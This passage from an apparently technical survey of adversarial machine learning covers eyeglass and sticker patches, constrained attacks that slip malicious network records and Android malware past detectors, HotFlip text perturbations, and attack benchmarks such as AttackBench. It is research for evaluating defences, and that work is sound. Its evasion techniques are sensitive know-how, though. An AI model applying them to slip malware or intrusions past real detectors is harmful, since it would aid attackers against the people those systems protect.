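Patches are outside the training set for another reason. They change few pixels, but by many times ε. To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues added simulated eyeglasses to faces, using a network that recognises ten people, and simulated stickers to 40 photographs of stop signs. The original networks were 98.94% accurate on faces and 100% on the stop signs. The researchers then applied two standard defences: adversarial training with PGD on the whole image, and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer.

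Neither adversarial training nor smoothing worked well. Against strong eyeglass attacks, the best adversarially trained network was less than 40% accurate, and its accuracy on unaltered faces had dropped below 70%. Smoothing left accuracy under 20%, and often close to zero. On stop signs, the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50%, and most versions were hardly better than no defence. Smoothing did better there, at slightly above 60%.

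Wu and colleagues confirmed that the training had worked by testing the networks against the attacks they had trained for. With a whole-image budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of PGD, the ordinary face network got every image wrong, while a network trained on gradually larger budgets up to 8/255 was 69.4% accurate. Yet networks trained this way did even worse against the glasses than the one that stayed below 40%. By the first-order estimate, the glasses should be about as strong as that whole-image attack. They were much stronger, presumably because the training had reduced the network's response to small changes but not to large ones.

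Their alternative is to add an adversarial rectangle to each training image. The method finds a damaging position for the rectangle, fills it using PGD, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face and 5% of a sign. In the face training, pixels inside the rectangle could change by up to half their full range.

Accuracy on stop signs with adversarial stickers stayed above 90% when training tried every position for the rectangle, and at about 85% when it tried only positions shortlisted using gradients. The network still recognised every unaltered stop sign, but its accuracy over all 16 kinds of sign fell from 98.7% to about 95%. The face network became much more robust to the glasses than under either standard defence. It also withstood adversarial patches covering 20% of the image, twice the area used in training, whereas the standard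 defences did poorly once a patch covered 10%.

Glasses and stickers aren't single rectangles, so the networks had learned something more general than the shape used in training. It is unclear how much more general, because every attack in the study covers part of the image with strong noise, and the test sets held only 470 face images and 40 stop signs. Because all of the attacks were digital, Wu and colleagues regard their accuracy figures as a lower bound for accuracy against printed versions, which also have to work from different viewpoints. The stop signs that fooled a network as digital images but never in print support this view.

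## Inputs whose features obey rules: network traffic, tables, programs and text

The fields of a network log or a loan application depend on one another in ways that the pixels of a photograph don't, so an attacker who changes one field may have to change others too. For example, TCP and UDP are both protocols for sending data over the internet, but only TCP uses connection flags, so a record of a UDP connection with TCP flags describes traffic that can't exist. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that checks for such records could discard them.

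### Validity

An input is valid if some real object could have produced it. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) express validity as four kinds of rules. The attacker can't change some features, such as the 19 in their loan data that the lender controls. Others have lower and upper bounds, which may depend on the original value, as when an attacker can add network connections but not remove them. Each feature also has a type: continuous, whole number or category. The remaining rules relate features to each other. For instance, the host name in a web address can't be longer than the whole address.

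The attacker solves the same problem as before, except that x + δ must also obey every rule. A mask keeps the fixed features unchanged, and separate limits for each feature enforce the bounds, but neither enforces types or relationships. Software usually stores a category using one-hot encoding, a group of features with one for each possible value, where the actual value gets a 1 and the rest get 0. A gradient step treats these ones and zeros as ordinary numbers.

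An invented traffic record shows what can go wrong. The attacker can't change the round-trip time and has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 in scaled units. One unit is 25 packets, 1,500 bytes per packet or 20,000 bytes in total, depending on the feature.

| Feature | Rule | Original | Masked sign step | Repaired afterwards | Step that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip time | fixed | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
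| TCP, UDP | one is 1, the other 0 | 1, 0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Packets | whole number, can't fall | 10 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Bytes per packet | at most 1,500 | 500 | 650 | 650 | 350 |
| Total bytes | packets × bytes per packet | 5,000 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 3,500 |

The masked step doesn't change the round-trip time, but it breaks every other kind of rule. The protocol is nine-tenths TCP, the packet count has fallen to 7.5, which isn't a whole number, and that many packets of 650 bytes don't add up to 3,000 bytes.

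Repairing the record makes it valid but can undo the attack. Suppose the loss rises by 1 per unit of packet size and falls by 2 per unit of total bytes. The masked step would raise the loss by 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 through these two features. But in the repaired record, ten packets of 650 bytes make 6,500 bytes, which is 0.075 units above the original total, so the loss changes by 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.05, leaving it lower than if the record had not been changed.

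An attacker can avoid this by accounting for the rule when computing the gradient. With ten packets, raising the packet size by one unit raises the total by 0.75 units. By the chain rule, the loss changes by 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5 per unit of packet size, so making the packets smaller raises the loss. The resulting record, shown in the last column, is valid and raises the loss by 0.05.

### Ways to keep an input valid

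The chain rule helps only when a formula gives one feature in terms of others. Many rules don't have that form, and researchers handle them in several ways.

The simplest approach is to perturb only features that no rule connects to anything else. An ordinary mask is then enough, but there may be few such features, and they may not include the ones that most affect the model's output.

A saliency-guided attack can enforce the rules while it selects features. It makes a full change to one feature at a time, so it can set a category to a new value and then remove from its search domain every feature incompatible with that value.

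A gradient attack can repair its intermediate result after every step. As with a mask, this works better than correcting only the finished perturbation. Repairing a total takes a single calculation, but logical rules are harder because fixing one may break another. To handle logical rules, Sheatsley and colleagues adapt DPLL, a standard algorithm for solving logical formulas, to change the offending features until the record obeys every rule or exceeds the budget.

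Another approach subtracts from the loss a penalty that is zero when a rule holds and grows with the size of the violation. For a rule that a can't exceed b, the penalty can be a − b when that is positive and zero otherwise. When the rule is broken, the penalty adds a term to the gradient that points back towards valid inputs. But an input that breaks a rule slightly is still invalid, and a penalty large enough to prevent small violations can outweigh the classifier's loss.

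An attacker can also search without gradients by trying many candidates and checking each against the rules. This works for any rule a program can check and for models without gradients, such as decision trees, but it takes many more forward passes.

### Saliency maps on network records

An intrusion detector classifies records of network traffic as benign or as a type of attack. *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) adapted JSMA, the greedy saliency attack, to make malicious records look benign without breaking the rules that traffic features obey. One of the paper's datasets, NSL-KDD, has 41 features, which become 123 after one-hot encoding.

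They call the protocol a primary feature because it limits the values of the other features. They allow a feature with a protocol if at least one training record contains both. TCP allows 112 features, UDP 27, and ICMP, which carries control and error messages, 29.

Unlike the original JSMA, Adaptive JSMA chooses whether to raise or lower each feature. Suppose it changes a UDP record's service from TFTP to FTP, another file-transfer protocol. FTP needs TCP, so the attack also switches the protocol to TCP, sets to zero every feature that TCP doesn't allow, and limits later changes to TCP features.

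The researchers trained five small networks on separate parts of NSL-KDD and five more on a newer dataset, UNSW-NB15. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack succeeded in 99% to 100% of attempts on NSL-KDD and 100% on UNSW-NB15. The same attack succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts on handwritten digits and traffic signs, which have no such rules. In a sample NSL-KDD run, it changed about four features per record.

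The detectors were not very good even on unaltered records. In the sample run, the network had already labelled 2,532 of the 6,416 malicious records as benign, so the attack was needed only for the other 3,884. The overall success rate also obscures how poorly the attack did on U2R records, which describe an ordinary user gaining administrator rights. It worked on only 3.99% of them, compared with 99% or more of the records for three other attack types. If the sample run had the 99% success rate reported for the same network, at most about 60 of the attempts were on U2R records.

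The researchers then combined the rules with a mask. They protected random sets of the original 41 features, up to 1,500 sets of each size, and attacked the malicious records that the network classified most confidently. The success rate started to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and was slightly below 50% with five. This fits the results for random masks on images, where an attack with more budget than it needed also still worked when most features were protected. However, the mask restricts only the saliency search. In the algorithm as printed, the step that resolves rule violations can still switch the protocol and set features to zero without checking whether they are protected.

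An altered record may also be valid but no longer describe a working attack. The Adaptive JSMA's most frequent changes were setting the service to IRC, a chat protocol, and raising a count of file accesses, because training records with these properties were mostly benign. The rules allow a denial-of-service record to become IRC traffic, but it is unclear whether that traffic would still overwhelm its target. Sheatsley and colleagues worked with feature values rather than live traffic, and they concede that it is difficult to check whether an attack still works. They suggest that a traffic generator could turn the altered records back into real traffic.

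### Gradients and search on tables

Simonetto and colleagues compared gradient attacks with search on four datasets that have many more kinds of rules. The phishing data describes web addresses using 63 features, with 14 relationships between the features. The loan data has ten relationships, seven of them nonlinear, and the intensive-care data has 30. The botnet data describes traffic from hijacked computers. It has 360 rules and 756 features, 432 of which the attacker can change.

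The starting point was CPGD, an earlier version of PGD that adds penalties for broken rules to the loss. It lowered accuracy by only 4.9 percentage points at most on any of the 20 combinations of dataset and network. Much of this weakness comes from how quickly its steps shrink. With ten iterations and the published schedule, each step is a tenth of the one before. If the program scales each gradient to length one, the ten steps together cover only about 11% of the budget.

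Their replacement, CAPGD, keeps the penalties and takes its adaptive step size and momentum from APGD. It starts from two points, the original record and a random one within the budget. After each step, it repairs every feature that a rule defines by a formula. CAPGD found adversarial examples for 6,597 records on which neither CPGD nor LowProFool, another gradient attack for tables, had succeeded. It also succeeded on all 135 records that those two had attacked successfully.

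Removing the repair step weakened the attack only on the loan data, where accuracy under attack for one network rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. The repair doesn't handle the phishing rules, which are inequalities and conditions such as "an address that contains 'http' must contain a slash". The adaptive step size mattered on all three datasets where CAPGD worked.

For search, the researchers used MOEVA, an evolutionary algorithm that combines and alters candidate records and keeps the best for the next round. At their settings, it makes 100 new candidates in each of 100 rounds. They also built a combined attack, CAA, which runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed.

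The table gives accuracy under attack and total run time for seven of the 20 combinations. All attacks had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on scaled features, and an invalid result counted as a failed attack. TabTransformer, VIME and TabNet are neural networks designed for tabular data.

| Data and network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD, MOEVA, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6% | 10.9% | 18.2% | 8.9% | 1, 75, 17 |
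| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 1, 49, 13 |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 5, 124, 83 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 5, 77, 25 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7, 157, 182 |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 4, 107, 116 |
| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 4, 98, 110 |

Outside the botnet data, CAPGD was stronger than MOEVA on ten of the 15 combinations and took a small fraction of the time. This contradicts the usual view that gradients are of little use once features obey rules. On the botnet data, no gradient attack succeeded, while search defeated TabNet completely. The likely reason is the number of rules. Breaking any one of the 360 invalidates a record, and neither a penalty nor a repair of some of the features guarantees that all the rules hold at once.

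The two methods also succeed on partly different records. Among CAPGD, MOEVA and another search attack, BF*, CAPGD was the only one to succeed on 477 records, and MOEVA was the only one to succeed on 953. CAA therefore did at least as well as MOEVA everywhere, and up to 21.7 points better. It was up to five times faster than MOEVA when CAPGD succeeded on most records, but slightly slower on the botnet data, where running CAPGD first wasted time. BF* beat CAA on one combination, by 0.6 points, but was up to 418 times slower.

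### Programs: features that an attacker can only add

As with PDF files, adding to a program is usually safer than removing something from it. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016) used this to avoid most of the rules that features must obey. They used DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 Android apps, including over 5,000 malicious ones. Each app is represented by a list of ones and zeros recording which properties it has, such as using a certain system call or having internet access.

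Their version of JSMA can change features only from 0 to 1, and only those that represent entries in the manifest file, which describes the app to the phone. The mask's permitted region is therefore the set of absent manifest features, and it shrinks by one with every change. At each step, the attack computes the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to each of these features and switches on the feature with the largest derivative. Because it uses probabilities instead of logits, it does not need to consider pairs of features and has only one sign condition. The attack fails if no permitted derivative is positive or if it reaches its limit on additions.

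The attack made the networks misclassify up to 85% of malicious apps. The researchers measured this on feature lists and relied on their choice of manifest entries to keep the apps working. Using fewer features in the detector didn't help and sometimes made the attack easier. Defensive distillation reduced misclassification a little, and retraining on adversarial examples helped most of the networks.

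*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) repeated the add-only attack with at most 25 additions. The attack evaded detection for 33% of malicious apps in one version of the DREBIN data and for 100% in another dataset, APDS. The average number of additions was 1.89 on DREBIN and 13.57 on APDS. An add-only attack works only if the model treats the presence of some feature as a sign that an app is harmless, so it would fail against a detector that responds only to suspicious features.

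Some detectors read a program's raw bytes instead of a list of properties. The equivalent restriction is to add bytes only at the end of the file, which leaves the existing code where it was. As with any mask, the usefulness of this added region depends to first order on how much of the gradient falls there. A detector that reads only the beginning of a file, for example, would ignore everything added after that point. Bytes are also codes rather than quantities, so moving one a little way along the gradient has no meaning. Code 65 isn't a slightly weaker version of code 66. Letters and words have the same problem.

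### Swapping characters and words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, solve this by using the gradient to compare complete swaps. Each position in the text is a one-hot list, with a 1 for the character that is there. Replacing character a with character b at position i changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

∂L/∂xᵢ,b − ∂L/∂xᵢ,a,

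where xᵢ,b is the entry for character b at position i. If the derivative is 0.2 for the current letter and 1.1 for another, the swap should raise the loss by 0.9.

One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every possible swap. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing each swap directly would take 13,800 forward passes. The estimates can be wrong, since a swap is a large step. To make several changes, the attack therefore recomputes the gradient after each one and uses beam search, which keeps the best few partly altered texts at every stage. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, because all the later characters in the word move by one place.

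To protect certain positions, such as a name or a quotation, the attacker has to remove swaps at those positions from the list of candidates. Zeroing the gradient there is not enough, because every swap at a protected position would then have an estimated effect of exactly zero, and one of them would rank first if all the permitted swaps had negative estimates.

The researchers attacked a character-level network that sorts news stories into four subjects. They didn't allow changes that turned one known word into another, since those could alter the meaning. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the network move a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology. When the attack could change up to 10% of the characters, the network misclassified more than nine in ten stories with at least 90% confidence. People's median accuracy fell only from 87.49% on the original stories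 to 85.71% on the altered ones.

An attack limited to swapping characters succeeded 98.16% of the time. Adversarial training on HotFlip's own examples lowered the rate to 69.32%, while training on noise added to the network's internal representation of each character lowered it only to 87.43%. Training on misspelled text therefore worked better than training on perturbations that no text could produce.

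Words need stricter rules, because replacing "good" with "bad" changes the correct answer along with the model's. The estimate is the same, and *OutFlip* (2021) writes it out with conditions on which words can replace each other. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the two words to be the same part of speech and close in meaning, as measured by how the model represents them. They also protected common words such as "the" and "of", and ruled out swaps between forms of the same word. They tested the attack on a network that judges whether film reviews are positive. With one or two swaps, they found only 41 adversarial examples, which is 2% of the reviews the network had classified correctly. The rules surely account for part of the gap between 98% and 2%, but the network, the task and the number of changes also differed.

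### Do rules make a model safer?

Rules, like a mask, only remove options, so they can't strengthen the best possible attack. Studies disagree about how much they weaken it. The clearest evidence that rules offer protection comes from checking finished adversarial examples for validity. In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025) ran seven standard attacks, including FGSM, PGD, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, on malicious NSL-KDD records. Up to 80.3% of the results were invalid. Counting only valid ones reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.8%. Carlini-Wagner produced the fewest invalid records, probably because its changes were small. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool produced no valid examples when run on a convolutional network.

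They conclude that rules make models more robust and that tests which ignore rules exaggerate the danger. The second conclusion is right, but the first doesn't follow, because none of the seven attacks tried to obey the rules. The experiment measures how often an attack produces a valid record by accident. On the same dataset, the Adaptive JSMA followed protocol rules at every step and succeeded at least 99% of the time. The networks and rules were not identical, but the contrast resembles the 2013 case in which researchers mistook the failure of an unsuitable attack for robustness in PDF detectors.

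The filter may also let through records that couldn't exist. As printed, it checks that each record has one protocol, a matching service and flag, and binary values that are all 0 or 1, but it doesn't check whether quantities such as duration and byte counts are consistent with each other.

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, concluded that rules don't appear to make a domain robust, but their 2021 paper argues that domains with rules are naturally more robust than images. In the 2021 paper, up to 82% of adversarial examples from standard attacks broke the rules, and enforcing the rules restored up to 34% of the model's accuracy. This is better evidence than filtering would give, because the researchers repaired invalid examples instead of discarding them. But repairing a finished attack can cancel its effect, as it did in the invented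 traffic record. They designed a new attack to make the repair easier, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The 2021 paper uses Valiant's algorithm to learn the rules from data. The algorithm starts with every possible rule and deletes each one that some training record breaks. If two yes-or-no features match in every training record, the remaining rules require them to match. If mismatched records are possible but too rare to appear in the training data, the algorithm keeps a false rule, which makes attacks look harder than they are. The researchers therefore aim for the most permissive set of rules, which gives the attacker the most freedom.

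The botnet results of Simonetto and colleagues offer the best evidence of real protection, because the attacks there tried to obey the rules. TabTransformer and another network, STG, kept 95.3% accuracy against every attack at the standard budget. At ten times that budget, TabTransformer kept 86.5% and STG was unchanged, although both fell to 0.0% on the phishing data. Longer searches didn't defeat them either, but that resistance may not hold if the search continues, since a third network, RLN, had 94.0% accuracy after 100 rounds of MOEVA, below 40% after 200 and zero after 1,000. Running the same attacks without the rules would show whether TabTransformer and STG resist because of the rules or because of something they learned.

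Some researchers deliberately ignore the rules and treat the result as a worst case. Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, let FGSM and PGD change every feature of phishing and network records by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They describe this as a realistic upper bound on what an attacker can do. Estimating a worst case requires a strong attack, but their PGD was weaker than FGSM. On the phishing data, accuracy fell from about 91% to 30% under FGSM but only to about 72% under PGD. They attribute this to the projection and the scaling of the features. A simpler explanation is that PGD took ten steps of 0.01, so it couldn't move any feature by more than 0.1, a third of the largest budget.

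Ignoring the rules makes more sense in training, because every valid perturbation within a budget is also allowed without the rules. Simonetto and colleagues trained their networks on ordinary PGD examples and attacked them with CAA. On the loan data, RLN's accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 63.0%, close to its 69.5% without an attack, while VIME's rose only from 2.4% to 10.4%. TabNet's accuracy on unaltered loan records fell to zero. TabNet scored 91.8% under attack on the phishing data, but the test included only phishing addresses, so a network that labeled every address as phishing would have scored 100%.

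## Comparing methods by effectiveness and cost

Simonetto and colleagues tested every attack on their tabular data with the same networks, budget and rules, so readers can compare the success rates directly. Such controls are rare in papers that propose attacks on image classifiers. Cinà and colleagues, who built AttackBench, point out that each new attack outperforms its predecessors in its own paper, but the papers use different models, code and amounts of computation.

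### Why published comparisons mislead

The ranking of two attacks can depend on how effectiveness is measured. Suppose attack A succeeds on 50% of images at a budget of 2/255 and on 80% at 8/255, while attack B succeeds on 30% and 100%. A has the smaller median perturbation, but B has the higher success rate at 8/255, so a paper could truthfully report either attack as more effective.

Attacks also differ in their goals and losses. A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one, and Reddy and Gujral used two definitions of success within a single comparison. An attack run with cross-entropy can look weak when another loss would have worked much better.

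Attacks also differ widely in how much computation they use. By default, most implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack take 10,000 steps for each value of the constant c they try. Each step takes two passes through the network, so each value of c takes 20,000 passes, compared with 80 for a 40-step run of PGD.

The code may also be at fault. Library developers often rewrite an attack without checking their version against the original program, and many programs return the last perturbation they computed even if an earlier one was better.

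### How AttackBench works

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. Cinà and colleagues ran all of them untargeted on five CIFAR-10 networks and a selection on four ImageNet networks. The networks date from 2023 or earlier.

Each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes together, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. The benchmark enforces this limit without changing the attack's code by putting the network inside a wrapper that counts passes. Once an attack has used them all, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation the attack found.

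The benchmark uses the smallest successful perturbation for each image, which a minimum-norm attack supplies directly. For a fixed-budget attack, the benchmark runs the attack at ten budgets. It doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 steps.

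To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues plot the network's accuracy against ε and measure the area under the curve, A. They also draw a best-known curve, which uses the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image, and call its area A*. Both areas stop at ε₀, the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero accuracy. B is the area that an attack would leave if it never succeeded. The optimality score is

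(B − A) / (B − A*),

so an attack that always matches the best-known perturbation scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

In a hypothetical example, a network correctly classifies four images whose best-known perturbations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The area under each curve is the average perturbation, counting anything above ε₀ = 0.4 as 0.4. Here B is 0.4 and A* is 0.25. An attack that always needs twice the best-known perturbation has an area of 0.35, so it scores (0.4 − 0.35) / (0.4 − 0.25), or 33%.

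If the fourth image needed a perturbation of 4.0 instead of 0.4, the same attack would score 95%, even though it would still need twice the best-known perturbation for every image. The score rises because one very robust image widens the scale. The scores are therefore good for ranking attacks on the same network, but a score of 95% on one network and 85% on another doesn't show that the attack did better on the first. A score near 100% also doesn't mean that the attack found the true minimum, since all the tested attacks may have missed it.

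### Scores, passes and seconds

The table shows results against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 2023. DDN (decoupled direction and norm) is a minimum-norm attack that takes steps of a set length along the gradient. It shrinks its ℓ2 budget whenever the current image fools the model and enlarges it otherwise. All rows use ℓ2 except σ-zero, which minimises ℓ0, so its score is comparable only with those of other sparse attacks. The FGSM row is the ℓ2 version, which steps along the gradient instead of its sign. Passes and seconds are for the best implementation of each attack, and the times appear to be for a batch of 128 images.

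| Attack | Best implementation's score | Worst implementation's score | Passes per image | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.0% | 35.9% | 60 | 30 |
| PGD | 94.9% | 29.4% | 1,990 | 812 |
| APGD | 96.0% | 54.3% | 1,850 | 709 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.5% | 68.8% | 2,000 | 299 |
| DDN | 96.6% | 96.3% | 1,998 | 278 |
| σ-zero (ℓ0) | 99.8% | only one tested | 1,998 | 292 |

The best versions of PGD, APGD, Carlini-Wagner and DDN are within two points of each other, but two implementations of the same attack can differ by 65 points. The choice of implementation therefore matters more than the choice among these four algorithms. A library with a good overall record can still contain a poor implementation. AdvLib supplies many of the benchmark's best results, but it also has the worst ℓ2 version of PGD, even though its ℓ∞ version scores 95.9% on the same network.

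Running time doesn't depend only on the number of passes. AdvLib's APGD uses slightly more passes than the original program and scores 95.7%, but it takes 277 seconds instead of 709. This is probably because only AdvLib lets each image in a batch have its own budget, so other programs have to process images with different budgets separately.

FGSM needs few passes because it computes one gradient for each budget ε it tries. It could reuse a single gradient for all of them, since the gradient at the original image doesn't change. Its score is low because it searches along only one straight line from the image. If the boundary is far away in that direction, no ε gives a small adversarial perturbation. On about 8% of the images, FGSM never fooled the network, however large the perturbation. The ℓ∞ version scores 60.3% on this network but 84.1% on one with a certified defence, probably because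 that network's output is closer to linear.

A few rows in the benchmark's appendix don't fit the definition of the score. An attack that fails on almost every image should score close to zero, but the torchattacks library's ℓ2 version of APGD scores 66.2% on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, where its success rate is 5.2% after a single forward pass.

Among sparse attacks, σ-zero had an average success rate of 98.4% on the CIFAR-10 networks and 99.8% on the ImageNet ones, compared with 66.7% and 39.2% for PGD₀. VFGA, by Combey and colleagues, stops as soon as the label changes and needed the least computation. It used about 400 passes on CIFAR-10 and had a success rate of 80.2% there, but only 63.6% on ImageNet.

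Cinà and colleagues list JSMA among their attacks, but their ℓ0 results cover six other programs and not JSMA. The limit of 2,000 passes would not have ruled it out. With ten classes, computing the whole Jacobian takes 11 passes per step, which allows 181 steps, enough to change 362 features two at a time. However, a pass count would not include the time JSMA spends searching over pairs of pixels, because that search uses no passes.

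The benchmark's developers planned to add new attacks continuously, but its coverage had not grown by 2025. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) still reports 102 implementations, with the attacks σ-zero, DDN, APGD and PDPGD performing best. The project's web page (Cinà, Rony, Pintor and colleagues) gives the same count.

### How one attack scored 91 in one library and 26 in another

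In Cinà and colleagues' tests on the CIFAR-10 networks, APGD in ℓ1 averaged 90.9% with the original program and 26% with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. (*Evaluating the Evaluators* credits the 90.9% to AdvLib, but AdvLib's scores on the five networks average about 81%.) By default, the toolbox starts from five random points and the original from one. With five starts, the attack uses up passes five times as fast at each budget, so it reaches the limit before trying the smaller budgets.

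Five starts would give a stronger attack than one for an evaluator who tests a single ε with no limit on passes. The 26% therefore reflects a default setting that doesn't suit this benchmark and isn't evidence that the toolbox computes APGD incorrectly.

The choice of loss made almost as much difference. On the ImageNet networks, the original APGD, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version, which used the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), scored 95.9% and 97.0%.

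Some implementations of the Carlini-Wagner attack differentiate two logits separately and then subtract the gradients, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient in one pass. Cinà and colleagues also found coding errors. For example, the DeepFool implementation in torchattacks crashes if an image's label equals the number of classes.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, so its magnitude doesn't affect the step length, and all the first-placed attacks vary their step size. Cinà and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

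### Taking attacks apart

A ranking of complete attacks can't show which part of an attack accounts for its performance. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, split eight known attacks into interchangeable parts and tested every combination. One of the eight, FAB, resembles DeepFool but moves back towards the original input whenever it crosses the decision boundary.

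| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, DLR, or simply the correct class's logit |
| Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
| Norm of the step | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Random start | yes or no |
| Change of variables | yes or no |
| Optimiser | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's momentum, or FAB's steps |

Multiplying the options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. DeepFool's formula is called a saliency map because, like JSMA's, it turns the Jacobian into one number per feature.

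The researchers ran the attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained networks for seven datasets: MNIST, clothing pictures, CIFAR-10, phishing pages, malware and two collections of network traffic. They didn't make the attacks obey the rules that connect features in the phishing, malware and network traffic data.

One measure of an adversarial example's cost is its perturbation size plus θ times the time taken to produce it, where θ ranges from 0 to 2. The usual assumption is θ = 0, which ignores computation time. With invented figures of 0.2 for size and 0.5 for time, the cost is 0.2 at θ = 0 and 1.2 at θ = 2.

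Sheatsley and colleagues rank attacks by area, much as AttackBench does, but with a different reference curve. Their reference is the accuracy left by the single best attack at each budget, whereas AttackBench picks the best attack for each image. If two attacks each fool a network on a different half of the images, AttackBench's reference falls to 0% accuracy while theirs stays at 50%.

No combination was best everywhere. On MNIST, the researchers compared how large a perturbation each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1%. The best ℓ2 attack, which combined DLR with APGD's momentum and no random start, needed half the perturbation of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which came 69th of 192. In ℓ∞, the best new combination needed only 8% less perturbation than APGD with DLR. DeepFool and FAB lowered accuracy faster than almost any other attack but never brought it below 1%, so they ranked near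 the bottom on this measure.

The researchers then compared the options for each part in 1,690 tests and found significant differences in about 90% of them. The change of variables lost all 86 significant comparisons that involved it. Random starts won 51 of 83, but they suit ℓ0 attacks poorly because perturbing every feature at the start uses up most of the budget. Adam won about half of the 503 comparisons in its group, more than any other optimiser.

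The result for Adam seems to conflict with AttackBench, where few of the best attacks use it. But most of the best attacks there shrink their steps on a schedule, and Adam also adapts its steps as it goes, so it may have been the best available substitute for a schedule.

Findings on which loss is stronger are harder to reconcile. Sheatsley and colleagues found that cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of comparisons on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, while Croce and Hein found DLR stronger on average on models trained for robustness. One possible reason is that Sheatsley and colleagues counted how often an option won across all budgets, while Croce and Hein averaged the accuracy left at a fixed budget. Another is that Sheatsley and colleagues trained their networks against PGD on cross-entropy, and they suggest that an attack does better when its loss matches the one used in training.

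Rankings also changed between settings. On MNIST, the ten best attacks against the ordinary network under ℓ2 had a median rank of 445 out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. The ranking on CIFAR-10 had little in common with those on the other datasets. An attack's success on MNIST is therefore little reason to expect it to do well on another model.

### When saliency maps paid for their cost

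JSMA's saliency map requires the Jacobian, which takes more backward passes to compute than a loss gradient. Sheatsley and colleagues tested a simplified version that scores single features instead of pairs and has no target class, so their results apply more to the idea behind the map than to the original attack.

Using no saliency map was better in 131 of 187 significant comparisons. On MNIST, JSMA needed an ℓ0 budget of 17% of the features and ranked about 30th of 192. The best ℓ0 attack, which used Adam, DLR and no map, needed 10%. The paper's advice on choosing a map is inconsistent. In its MNIST analysis, DeepFool's map was almost always better than JSMA's for ℓ0 attacks, but a later summary recommends JSMA's map over DeepFool's for the same case.

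Maps did better on undefended networks than on adversarially trained ones. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the reported figures imply that DeepFool's map beat using no map in about 70% of comparisons, and that JSMA's map won as often as it lost. On adversarially trained networks, using no map beat DeepFool's map 74% of the time and JSMA's 79% of the time. These comparisons cover every value of θ, so most of them include the computation needed for the Jacobian. This extra computation should matter least when there are only two classes, as in phishing detection, because the whole Jacobian then takes two backward passes.

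### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a particular program with particular settings may fail to find one that does exist. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's robustness. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022) that many defences gave a false sense of robustness by making gradient attacks fail, and that more rigorous tests later broke those defences.

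An overconfident softmax is only one source of obfuscated gradients. Others include rounding the input, which has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and adding a random layer, which gives a different gradient each time.

AttackBench includes a network with obfuscated gradients. Each layer keeps only its k largest activations and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change in the input can alter which ones are kept and change the output abruptly. The table compares ℓ2 scores on this network with scores on the adversarially trained network from the earlier table, using the same program for both. ALMA is another minimum-norm attack.

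| Attack | Adversarially trained network | Network with obfuscated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| DDN | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| ALMA | 98.4% | 37.6% |
| FAB | 93.6% | 1.4% |
| DeepFool | 50.0% | 0.9% |

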